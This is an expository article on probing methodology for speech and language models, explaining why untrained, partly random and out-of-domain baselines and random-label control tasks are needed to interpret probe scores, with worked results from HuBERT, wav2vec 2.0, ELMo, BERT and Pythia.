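# Untrained and Out-of-Domain Baselines in Probing Studies of Speech and Language Models

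## What a probe score says and what it leaves open

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network holds at each stage of its processing. These networks are made of stacked layers, each of which takes lists of numbers from the layer below, combines them using its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and passes new lists upward. The lists produced for a given input are the network's activations. In a speech model, each list, or vector, corresponds to about 20 milliseconds of sound; in a text model, it corresponds to a word or part of one. The numbers have no labels and nobody chose their meaning, so researchers can't interpret them by eye. Instead, they train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts a labelled property from the activations, such as the speech sound at that moment or the word's part of speech. If the probe predicts well on examples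 it wasn't trained on, the activations contain enough information to recover the property, but this doesn't show that the network uses that information.

A network with random weights can give a good probe score, so a good score alone doesn't show that a trained network has learned phonemes. Many studies therefore repeat the probing on an untrained copy of the network, or on copies trained on unrelated data, and compare the scores.

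### A probe for phonemes

Phonemes are the sounds that distinguish one word from another, like the /k/ of "cat" and the /b/ of "bat". Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, trained phoneme probes on two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, as a check within a larger study of words. Their recordings came from LibriSpeech, a corpus of English audiobook readings, with one of 42 labels for every 20-millisecond frame (three of the labels cover silence and other non-speech). For a frame with activation vector h, a linear softmax probe gives label k the probability

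p(k | h) = exp(a_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j · h + b_j)

which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write more compactly as softmax(Ah + b). Each label has its own weights a_k and offset b_k. The probe takes a weighted sum of the entries of h for each label, and the division turns the 42 sums into probabilities that add up to one. With 768 entries in h, that makes 42 × 768 + 42 = 32,298 numbers to fit. Training adjusts them to make −log p(correct label | h) as small as possible on average, while the network's own weights stay frozen. A probe this simple cannot do much computing of its own, which is the usual argument for it.

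The score has to come from held-out data. Huo and Dunbar used five-fold cross-validation, in which they trained the probe on four fifths of the data, measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth, and averaged the results after each fifth had been held out once. On HuBERT, accuracy rose from 0.46 at the last convolutional layer to 0.70 at the first transformer layer and 0.87 at the top three. On wav2vec 2.0, it rose from 0.51 to a peak of 0.85 at the ninth transformer layer, then dropped to 0.74 in the last two.

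A probe score depends on how the data are divided. *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) probed whether a speaker's pitch was high or low for that speaker, and kept 6 of its 20 speakers entirely for testing because a probe could otherwise memorise each person's range. The score also depends on the measure. For the ninth layer of wav2vec 2.0, *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reports a phone-label accuracy of 76.4%, or 70.3% if rare sounds count as much as common ones. Huo and Dunbar reported 85% for that layer, but the two studies differ in their labels, data and fitting procedure, so neither study gives a definitive phoneme score for wav2vec 2.0.

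### The networks that recur

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that takes in the raw waveform. Seven convolutional layers, which slide small filters along the recording, produce one vector every 20 milliseconds, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. Twelve transformer layers follow in the base model (24 in the large one), where every position can draw on every other position in the utterance. During training, about 49% of the time steps were masked before they reached the transformer. For each masked step, the network had to pick the right representation from a set that included 100 decoys from elsewhere in the same utterance. The base model was trained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech without transcripts, so its training used no phoneme labels.

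HuBERT has nearly the same architecture but a different training objective. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) sorted the frames of the training audio into clusters and trained the network to predict the cluster numbers of masked frames. The first round of training used 100 clusters of MFCCs, a compact summary of the short-term spectrum, and the second used 500 clusters of activations from the sixth transformer layer of the first-round model. Such clusters already correlate with speech sounds, so a phoneme probe on HuBERT partly recovers information that was in the training targets.

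BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is the standard text model in this literature. Its base version has twelve transformer layers, 768 numbers per vector and 110 million parameters. An embedding table supplies a vector for each of 30,000 word pieces, so word identity enters before any layer uses context. In training, the network learns to predict 15% of the pieces in a text, most of them hidden, from the words on both sides. It also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. The training text was 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia.

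Pythia is a family of text models that predict the next token from the preceding ones. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a large collection of English text, with the data always in the same order. They released 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each model, including one from initialisation, so anyone can download the untrained version.

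### Where a high score can come from

Tanibata and colleagues trained their own HuBERT and probed it during training. At the end, the best layer reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 0.76 for both phoneme identity and phoneme boundaries. After the first 100 training steps, the score had been about 0.18 for identity and 0.65 or higher for boundaries. The two tasks have different chance levels, so the matching final scores are a coincidence. Someone who probed only the finished model could not have known that pretraining built most of its ability to identify phonemes but little of its ability to detect their boundaries.

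Several things can lift a score, and each calls for its own comparison.

| Possible source of the score | Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven label frequencies | Chance, or always guessing the most common label | No activations at all |
| The input itself | Input baseline: a probe on simple features such as a spectrogram or word identities | The network drops out |
| The probe's own learning | Control task with random labels | The labels |
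| The architecture | Untrained baseline: same architecture, random weights | The weights |
| The training objective | Same architecture and data, another objective | The objective |
| The training data | Out-of-domain baseline: same architecture, trained on data without the property | The data |

The lowest baseline for a probe is guessing the most common label, which would score 11.6% in Huo and Dunbar's study. Shen and colleagues found that all their speaker and phone probes beat this kind of guessing at every layer of every model, which is a good reason not to be impressed when a probe does so.

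Input baselines are more demanding. In the tutorial notebook *Probing exercise*, Pouw (2025) predicts the positions of one speaker's tongue, lips and jaw from wav2vec 2.0 activations, with 50 sentences for training and 10 for testing. For the front-back position of the tongue blade, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.81 at the best layer. A probe on 13 MFCCs per frame, with no network, reached 0.58. At the eleventh layer the correlation fell to 0.46, below this baseline, so the network had made information present in the sound harder to extract linearly. The comparison also favors the network somewhat, since an MFCC frame covers 25 milliseconds and a transformer activation can draw on the whole sentence. Some of the margin at the best layer may come from context and width, which the architecture has before any training.

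The choice of input features can also decide the result. *[b] = [d]* tests whether arithmetic works on the vectors of speech sounds, for example whether [d] minus [t] plus [p] lands near [b]. The last layer of HuBERT succeeded on 94% of these analogies, MFCCs on 19% and mel spectrograms on none (*[b] = [d]* (2026)). MFCCs are computed from the mel spectrogram and contain no more information than it does, so their higher score comes from the form of that information. This analogy test is not a probe, but the same problem applies to probing, where an input baseline with badly chosen features will exaggerate the network's advantage.

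For text, the obvious input feature is the word. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can predict the part of speech just by recognising the word. Shen and colleagues predicted parts of speech from static word vectors, which don't change with the sentence, and got 62.8% of them right.

The effects of the objective and the data are harder to separate, because training a network involves both. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 share an architecture and a corpus, so a difference between them is some evidence about the objective, although their training recipes differ in other ways. Tanibata and colleagues made a tighter comparison between HuBERT's two training rounds, which differ only in the target labels. After 250,000 updates in each, the best layer for phonemes was the fifth in round one and the ninth in round two. Isolating the effect of the data requires an out-of-domain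 baseline. For a claim about phonemes, this could be the same architecture trained with the same objective on environmental sounds.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of probing in text models, argues that a probe score depends on the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probing data, so a score like 87.8 can't be judged high or low without a comparison. Few experiments had trained one model on different datasets, and the survey asks for more. Researchers were already comparing scores against majority guesses, static word vectors and randomised models, and sometimes against an upper bound such as human performance. They were also drawing conclusions about the "quality" or "readability" of representations without defining either word. Belinkov thought absolute claims about quality were hard to defend, and saw more promise in comparing how easily a property can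 be extracted from different representations. The survey recommends setting upper and lower bounds and using proper controls, though not every control in every study.

### Testing the probe, testing the origin

The control Belinkov discussed at most length came from Hewitt and Liang. Their worry was that a probe with enough labelled examples can learn a task by itself, from almost any activations that keep the input intact. To measure this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag out of 45 and relabelled the corpus accordingly. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it is an adverb wherever it occurs. No grammar can help with such a task; the probe has to recognise the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the difference:

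selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an older text model with two recurrent layers, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer improved accuracy on real tags by only 0.1 points but greatly increased the probe's capacity to memorise.

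Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controlled baselines but object that the control task used to measure selectivity hardly resembles language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible solver only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the mistaken assumption that activations contribute nothing when labels are random. This explanation seems right, because the probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if it can identify the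 word from the activations, and some activations make this easier than others.

Control tasks have spread nonetheless. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the baseline for probe performance, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the random-tag recipe to part-of-speech data almost unchanged. Linear probes are now the usual choice as well. Tanibata and colleagues, whose probe had a hidden layer, repeated their phoneme analysis without it and found that the same model layers performed best. Other studies adapt the control to a particular shortcut that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early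 positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position, and found positive selectivity for all 50 probes in its main analysis.

A control task keeps the network and changes the labels. It therefore tests the probe, or more exactly what the probe can memorise from those activations. An untrained baseline keeps the labels and changes the weights, and so tests where the information came from. Hewitt and Liang ran both on ELMo. Their baseline put recurrent layers with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, which makes it a partly random baseline. These are the linear probe's results for parts of speech, in per cent:

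| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probing accuracy for parts of speech is only 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on random weights, but Hewitt and Liang argue that training still taught the layer something about parts of speech. Their random-tag results show that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so they infer that a probe that still reaches 96.6% must be relying on something other than word identity. This is a reasonable inference from the selectivity figures, but selectivity cannot replace the untrained baseline, because the random recurrent layers have a selectivity of 20.6 despite having learned nothing. On the harder task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, a simple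 bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the random layers and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer, so training the recurrent layers added nearly ten points.

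## Why an untrained network scores above chance

An untrained network can score above chance because the probe on top of it still learns from labelled examples. Random layers preserve a surprising amount of information about the labels in a form that a linear probe can use, which raises the score. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a probe on random recurrent layers reached 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging. Those layers used ELMo's trained word vectors, but probes on networks with no trained weights also beat chance on many tasks.

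### What random layers preserve

No layer, trained or random, can add information about the label to what the input already holds. This is the data processing inequality. If T is the label, X the input and R the activations that the network computes from X, then

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X)

Here I(T; X) = H(T) − H(T | X) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label. Training on a great deal of text or speech doesn't raise this limit, because I(T; X) already measures what an ideal reader, who knows exactly how inputs relate to labels, could learn from the input. X has to be the whole sentence or recording, because the activation at one position may contain information from the rest of the sentence, and so can hold more about a word's part of speech than the word alone does.

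*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* assumes that BERT always produces different activations for different sentences, and concludes that the activations contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence. The same argument applies to a copy of BERT with random weights. On this view, training can't add information and can only make the existing information easier to extract.

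*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a randomly initialised decoder-only transformer, such as Pythia, almost surely gives different prompts different activations at the last token. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of all the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, because softmax attention, normalisation and smooth activation functions are all real-analytic. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of hitting. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, weights that pass the embedding straight through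 will separate them. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can separate them by copying the first differing token to the last position.

Nikolaou and colleagues also proved that gradient descent preserves this property, so trained and untrained models both have it. They then compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts in trained models and found no two with the same activations. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, though, the closest pair was only 0.001 apart. Different vectors can still be far too close for a probe trained on a few thousand examples to tell apart. Nikolaou and colleagues are right that a failed probe doesn't mean the information is missing, but that is little help in predicting what a probe will score.

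The theorem also requires the input to be a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that the components of a transformer are not invertible, and that language models become invertible only when their inputs are restricted in this way. A speech model takes in a continuous waveform, which the theorem doesn't cover. For speech, a more useful question is what random layers do to distances.

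The classic result here is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Take n points and multiply each by a suitably scaled random matrix W with k rows. With high probability, every pair of points u and v satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖Wu − Wv‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

as long as k is at least some constant times (ln n)/ε². The number of dimensions the points started with doesn't matter, and the number of points matters only through its logarithm. For a single pair and Gaussian weights, the new squared distance has a standard deviation of √(2/k) relative to the old one. With k = 768, the width of BERT's base version, that is about 5%.

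In *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) proved that deep networks with Gaussian weights also embed their data in a distance-preserving way, even though their layers are nonlinear. They also argued that these networks treat inputs from the same class differently from inputs in different classes. *Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2017) describes each random layer as shrinking the distance between two inputs more when the angle between them is smaller, which would pull members of a class together. If this were true, it would explain much of why untrained networks score well.

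*Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) re-examines that claim, and a direct calculation goes against it. Take two inputs of equal length at an angle θ, and a wide layer of Gaussian units with the common activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If the weights are scaled to preserve distances before the ReLU, the layer multiplies the squared distance on average by

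1/2 − (sin θ − θ cos θ) / (2π(1 − cos θ))

In a wide layer with random weights, the ReLU multiplies the squared distance between two inputs of equal norm by close to 0.5 if they are nearly parallel, 0.34 if they are at right angles and 0.25 if they are opposite, so distances shrink most for the pairs with the largest angles. A pair that was closer than another before the layer is still closer after it. Although the layer doesn't sort inputs into classes, keeping this order is enough for many probing tasks.

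### How random units make a property readable

A linear probe can fail even when its input contains all the information it needs. The simplest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 if the result is positive. To get XOR right, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. But b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be zero or negative, and they add up to the same sum, so no choice of weights and bias works.

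One extra unit solves the problem:

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | x₁ + x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The unit in the fourth column is active only when both inputs are 1. It doesn't compute XOR, and nobody trained it to help with XOR. The probe computes XOR by learning weights of 1 and 1 for the inputs and −2 for this unit.

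Most of this unit's details don't matter. Suppose the unit is ReLU(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + c), with all three numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. If it is active for all four inputs or for none, its output is a linear function of x₁ and x₂ and adds nothing to what the probe can already compute from them. If it is active for only some of the inputs, the probe can (with probability one) combine it with x₁ and x₂ to get XOR exactly. About 45% of random units are useful in this way, so the chance that none of ten random units is useful is about 0.3%. The probe still needs access to x₁ and x₂ themselves, which a transformer's residual connections help keep available by adding each layer's input to its output.

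The argument extends well beyond XOR. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, consider two sets of points that lie at least a distance δ apart inside a ball of radius R. They first construct a layer by hand in which each unit cuts one point off from certain points of the other class, and show that a linear classifier can then separate the sets. A random unit has some small probability p of making any given cut. Adding more units never spoils a separation, since the classifier can give them zero weight, so a random layer only has to be wide enough to contain a usable version of every unit in the construction. For N points and an allowed failure probability η, a width of

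n ≥ log(N/η) / p

is sufficient when the weight vectors are random unit vectors.

This explains why wider random layers help, but it gives no guarantee for networks of realistic size. In the first of the two bounds, p contains the factor (δ²/8R²)^d, where d is the input dimension. Since δ can't exceed 2R, the factor is at most 2^(−d), so 768-dimensional inputs would require an impossibly wide layer. The second bound replaces the input dimension with a measure of how spread out the data are, which can be much smaller. In practice, random layers do far better than these worst-case bounds suggest. *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* (2021) cites several experiments in which a random network followed by a simple classifier gave surprisingly good results. It also cites evidence that architectures rank in nearly the same order with random weights as they do after training. An untrained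 baseline therefore measures the architecture, and a poor architecture will have a weaker baseline.

A wide enough random layer makes almost any labelling of the training points separable, even a meaningless one, so separating the training data does not guarantee a good score on held-out data.

### How neighbouring input reaches each position

Many labels depend on context, and a random network also supplies some context through its architecture alone. A convolution computes each output from a window of neighbouring inputs, whatever its weights are. A recurrent layer combines each input with the layer's previous state, so traces of earlier inputs persist. In attention, each position takes a weighted average over other positions. Models usually start with small random weights, which keep the attention scores near zero, so this average is nearly unweighted.

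*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) compared probes on an untrained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with probes on the word vectors below it. On parts of speech, the word vectors scored 90.2%, about the same as always choosing each word's most frequent tag (89.9%), while the first LSTM layer scored 93.7%. The gap was much larger for CCG supertags, which are detailed labels for how a word combines with the words around it. The word vectors scored 71.6% on these and the first LSTM layer scored 85.4%. A second random initialisation gave almost identical results, so the gaps were not due to one unusual set of random weights.

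The added accuracy comes from information about neighbouring words. When the same study probed random LSTMs for the identity of surrounding words, it found relatively more about nearby words in the lower layers and relatively more about distant words in the upper ones. Mixing in neighbours also has a drawback, because each position's own word makes up a smaller share of the vector. At the second random layer, part-of-speech accuracy fell back to 90.5%.

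Trained networks don't always beat these figures, so an untrained baseline isn't a lower bound on what a trained network will score. A bidirectional language model did beat them, scoring 92.0% on supertags at its first layer. A left-to-right language model scored 83.1%, below the untrained network, probably because supertags also depend on the words to the right. The worst result came from a network trained to generate a neighbouring sentence, whose second layer scored 44.3% on parts of speech.

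### Similar sounds and unrelated words

Speech and text differ sharply in how well a probe on random layers generalises to held-out examples.

Two recordings of /s/ have similar spectra, even when the speakers say different words. A random layer that receives spectra and roughly preserves distances will keep the two recordings close together, so a probe trained to recognise /s/ in some recordings will often recognise it in new ones. Models such as HuBERT take in the raw waveform instead, and two recordings of /s/ can look quite different sample by sample. However, each random convolutional filter responds to a different mixture of frequencies, and once the network has passed the filter outputs through a nonlinearity and averaged them over time, the result is something like a crude spectrum. An untrained HuBERT therefore provides a usable acoustic description of the sound.

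However, examples of the same phoneme can be far apart acoustically, such as a child's /a/ and a man's /a/. This may be why the HuBERT that Tanibata and colleagues trained was already fairly good at detecting phoneme boundaries after 100 steps but poor at identifying phonemes. A boundary often shows up as a change between adjacent frames, which random layers preserve, while identifying a phoneme requires different-sounding examples to have similar representations.

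In an untrained text model, each word begins as an independent random vector. In 768 dimensions, two such vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically within 0.04 of zero, so "dog" is no closer to "cat" than to "of". Random layers preserve this lack of similarity. A probe can therefore learn that the vector for "dog" means "noun", but this doesn't help it classify "cat".

A small example shows the effect on a score. Six nouns ("dogs", "cats" and so on) and six verbs ("bark", "sleep" and so on) are each given a random vector of 768 numbers. Pairing every noun with every verb makes 36 two-word sentences, such as "dogs bark". A linear probe has to label each word as a noun or a verb from its vector alone.

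Suppose the split is by sentence, with 27 sentences for training and 9 for testing, chosen so that every word still occurs in the training set. Twelve random vectors in 768 dimensions are linearly independent, so the probe can fit all twelve labels exactly. It then scores 100% on the 18 words in the test sentences, even though those sentences are new, because it has already fit a label to each word.

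Now suppose the vectors and labels stay the same, but the split is by word. The probe trains on four nouns and four verbs and is tested on the other two of each. The test vectors are unrelated to the training vectors, so each one is equally likely to fall on either side of the probe's boundary. The expected score is therefore 50%, which is chance.

Real corpora fall in between. If a share s of the test words also occur in training, and the probe is right on a fraction a of those and a fraction g of the others, its score is

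s·a + (1 − s)·g

With s = 0.95, a = 0.93 and g = 0.20, this comes to 89%, which would look respectable for a part-of-speech probe. If the data are split by word, s is zero and the score drops to 20%.

Holding out words stops a probe from relying on memorised word identities, but a random network on top of the word vectors still provides information about neighbours and positions, which can carry over to new words. In the toy sentences the noun always comes first, so a probe that can detect position would get every new word right.

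### Untrained Pythia on numbers, names and nouns

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how word identity can be mistaken for knowledge. The study probed Pythia-6.9B at many checkpoints, including the untrained model at step 0. The probe used the final activation at the end of a short prompt to choose between two balanced answers, so chance was 0.50. The tasks were to identify which of two numbers was greater or smaller, whether a comparison was true, whether the subject of a phrase like "The keys to the cabinet" was singular or plural, and which of two named people would receive an object.

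| Task | What training and test prompts could share | Step 0 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which number is greater | Individual numbers | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Which number is smaller | Individual numbers | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Is the comparison true | Individual numbers | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Who receives the object | Individual names | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Is the subject singular or plural | The phrase after the subject, but not the subject noun | 0.60 | 1.00 |

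An untrained model has not learned that 84 is more than 64, but He and colleagues suggest that the probe learns a value for each number from the identity of its token. They kept both orders of a pair in the same fold, so the probe was never tested on "84 or 64" after training on "64 or 84". But the 1,000 pairs came from only 98 numbers, so each number appeared in about 20 pairs. A number such as 95 is the larger one in nearly every pair, so the probe can assign its token a high value and use that value in a new pair. The network only has to carry the identities of the two numbers, and some trace of their order, to the last position.

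He and colleagues therefore don't count the numeric probes as evidence that the trained model encodes the comparison, even though the final scores are nearly perfect. A better test would hold out some numbers entirely.

The task with names shows how much order information survives random mixing. For each pair of names, the prompts came in two versions with the same tokens, and only their order determined who received the object. A probe on the untrained model still scored 0.92. On the singular or plural task, where all forms of a noun were in the same fold, the score was much closer to chance. Even this kind of split can leave clues, since a probe on the untrained model scored 0.73 on similar tasks in which a relative clause followed the subject.

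The same study contains a cleaner split by word, with probes tested only on tokens they had not trained on. Pythia's readout matrix has one row of weights for each token, which the model uses to score that token as the next word. He and colleagues trained probes to tell from a row whether its token belonged to a category such as nouns for animals. At step 0 of Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy across 35 categories was 0.499, which is chance. By the end of training it was 0.874, so training had given words of the same category similar rows.

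Variants of the same word, such as "dog" and "Dog", could still fall on opposite sides of the split. When He and colleagues kept such variants together, the final median fell to 0.841. One category, nouns for relations, dropped to exactly 0.500 at every checkpoint because its earlier success had come entirely from these variants.

### Random encoders on trained word vectors

If the word vectors are trained and only the layers above them are random, the network's input already places "dog" near "cat". In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested this setup with three random encoders that turn a sentence's pretrained word vectors into a single vector. One multiplied each word vector by a random matrix and pooled the results, another was a random LSTM, and the third was an echo state network, a random recurrent network whose memory of earlier inputs gradually fades. They trained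 only a logistic regression classifier on top.

Their comparison included two well-known trained encoders: InferSent, which was trained on labelled pairs of sentences, and SkipThought, which was trained for about a month on unlabelled books. Over ten tasks, such as classifying the sentiment of reviews or judging whether one sentence follows from another, InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average. SkipThought scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because SkipThought used older word vectors.

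The averages hide a pattern that their probing tasks bring out. These are accuracies in per cent:

| Probing task | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words is in the sentence | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Singular or plural subject | 81.5 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 84.8 | 86.2 |
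| Whether two adjacent words were swapped | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Whether two clauses were swapped | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Random encoders come close to the trained ones or beat them on tasks where the answer depends mostly on which words are present. The random projection ignores word order, so it scores at chance on detecting swapped neighbouring words. The random recurrent encoders do better on that task because their architecture combines words in sequence, and the echo state network beats InferSent. SkipThought beats all of them on both word-order tasks, so its training did contribute something that the ten-task average does not show.

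The number of dimensions also mattered. Pooling the 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% on classifying questions by type, while the random projection to 4,096 dimensions gave 88.8%, slightly above SkipThought's 88.4%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random one of the same dimension, because researchers using a 300-dimensional baseline would attribute to training an improvement that comes from the extra dimensions.

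## Which parts of the model are made random

Researchers use the term "untrained model" for several different baselines, and the choice of baseline can change the result by many points. *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) probed two multilingual text models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, for grammatical properties such as the tense of a verb or the case of a noun. Averaged over 247 tasks in 42 languages, the probe's accuracy on the trained mBERT was 90.4%. Accuracy was 23.4 points lower (67.0%) when every weight was random, and 16.9 points lower (73.5%) when the transformer layers were random but the embeddings were trained.

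### Five kinds of random network

| Baseline | What it keeps from training | What its distance from the target model reflects |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | No weights | All of training, including the embeddings |
| Random layers on trained embeddings | The embeddings | Training of the layers that use context |
| One random block | Every other block | What that block contributes to the trained network |
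| Weights shuffled within each layer | The values of the weights | The arrangement of the weights |
| Step 0 of the same run | No weights | All of training, from the run's own starting point |

A network with only random weights shows what a probe can get from the input and the architecture. It is easy to build, since the researcher just creates the model from its configuration without loading the trained weights. For wav2vec 2.0, Hugging Face hosts a ready-made copy called *random-wav2vec2-base*. A text model of this kind still has one part learned from data, the tokenizer, which splits words into pieces chosen from a corpus. The tokenizer may be why the fully random XLM-RoBERTa scored 70.1%, 3.1 points more than the fully random mBERT. Both models have twelve layers of width 768, but XLM-RoBERTa has a vocabulary of 250,000 pieces, compared with 118,000 for mBERT.

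A baseline that keeps the trained embeddings retains whatever training taught the model about individual words, so the comparison shows what the layers above learned to do with context. Training may have taught the model about the property even if the gain is zero, because the embeddings may already encode it.

Randomizing the weights of a single block tests how much the trained network depends on that block. An experiment on place names in Pythia uses random blocks. Residual connections add the block's output to the vector passing through, so a random block alters that vector without replacing it. If the random weights are small, the block adds little, and the effect is close to deleting it. If they are large, its output can be much larger than the rest of the vector, and the later trained blocks then receive input unlike anything in their training. A drop in score can therefore come from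 losing what the block computed or from disrupting the input to later blocks.

Training changes both the sizes of the weights and their arrangement, and size alone affects a network's activations. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) separates the two by shuffling the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. The benefit of pretraining on two synthetic tasks, Haystack and Addition, was highly sensitive to shuffling, so it didn't come from weight sizes alone. The study measured performance after fine-tuning, but shuffled weights would work equally well as a baseline for a probe.

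Reordering whole units, unlike shuffling individual weights, gives no baseline for probing. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which tests whether the language model Claude can tell from a network's weights what the network does, reorders the units of each hidden layer together with their connections. The network's outputs stay the same apart from rounding error. A linear probe would also score the same on the reordered activations, since its weights could be reordered to match.

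The step 0 checkpoint is a fully random network and the actual starting point of the run, so its initialisation is certain to be right. Later checkpoints from the same run show when the score rose. A fresh copy can only imitate that starting point, and its initialisation may be undocumented. The page for *random-wav2vec2-base*, for example, gives neither a seed nor an initialisation scheme. A run that began from another model's weights has no untrained step 0, because its first checkpoint is the other model.

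### Random vectors are not an untrained model

Some studies replace the activations themselves with random numbers. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,088 words and short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as referring to time, space, causality, character or none of these. A linear probe on BERT's last layer got 94% of the test items right. For the control, they gave each item a vector of 768 random numbers with the same overall variance as BERT's activations, and the probe scored 47%. They conclude that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

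The control shows only that the probe and the labels can't produce a high score by themselves. A fresh random vector has no connection to the word it stands for, so the probe can memorise the training items but has nothing to use on new ones. An untrained BERT would be a much harder baseline to beat, because it would give "he" a recognisable vector each time it occurred, and a probe could learn that "he" refers to a character. Pronouns make up 59.9% of the character items, and the training and test items came from the same chapters, so some of the 47-point gap must come from recognising words. Bei and colleagues want a future baseline that uses only parts of speech, because their labelling rules tied the categories closely to parts of speech.

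The control's 47% was also below the simplest baseline, since a probe that always chose "none of these" would have been right on 70.1% of the items. The control probably scored so low because the study weighted errors by the rarity of the label. An error on causality counted about 150 times as much as one on the most common category, which pushes a probe with no information towards rare labels. The study cites Hewitt and Liang for its control, but their control tasks randomise the labels, not the activations.

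*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a random projection, which keeps the trained model and multiplies its activations by a random matrix that reduces each one to 64 numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss estimate, this typically changes the squared distance between two activations by only about 18%, so the projection preserves much of what the model learned. The paper rightly calls this a test of compression and warns against reading it as a chance baseline.

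### Sentence encoders and the amount of probe data

An early large comparison came from Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, who probed whole-sentence vectors on ten tasks with 100,000 training sentences each. Their "untrained" encoders received pretrained fastText word vectors, so they were partly random baselines. Two of the encoders were the same bidirectional LSTM, with the sentence vector taken either from the last state or from the maximum of each unit over all positions. The third was convolutional. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent for the untrained encoder and then for one trained to translate English into French:

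| Probing task | LSTM, last state | LSTM, maximum | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words is in the sentence | 43.8 → 55.6 | 88.8 → 58.3 | 17.1 → 41.3 |
| Singular or plural subject | 84.7 → 89.7 | 85.8 → 90.3 | 72.2 → 88.8 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 76.3 → 81.6 | 71.8 → 81.9 | 47.5 → 77.6 |
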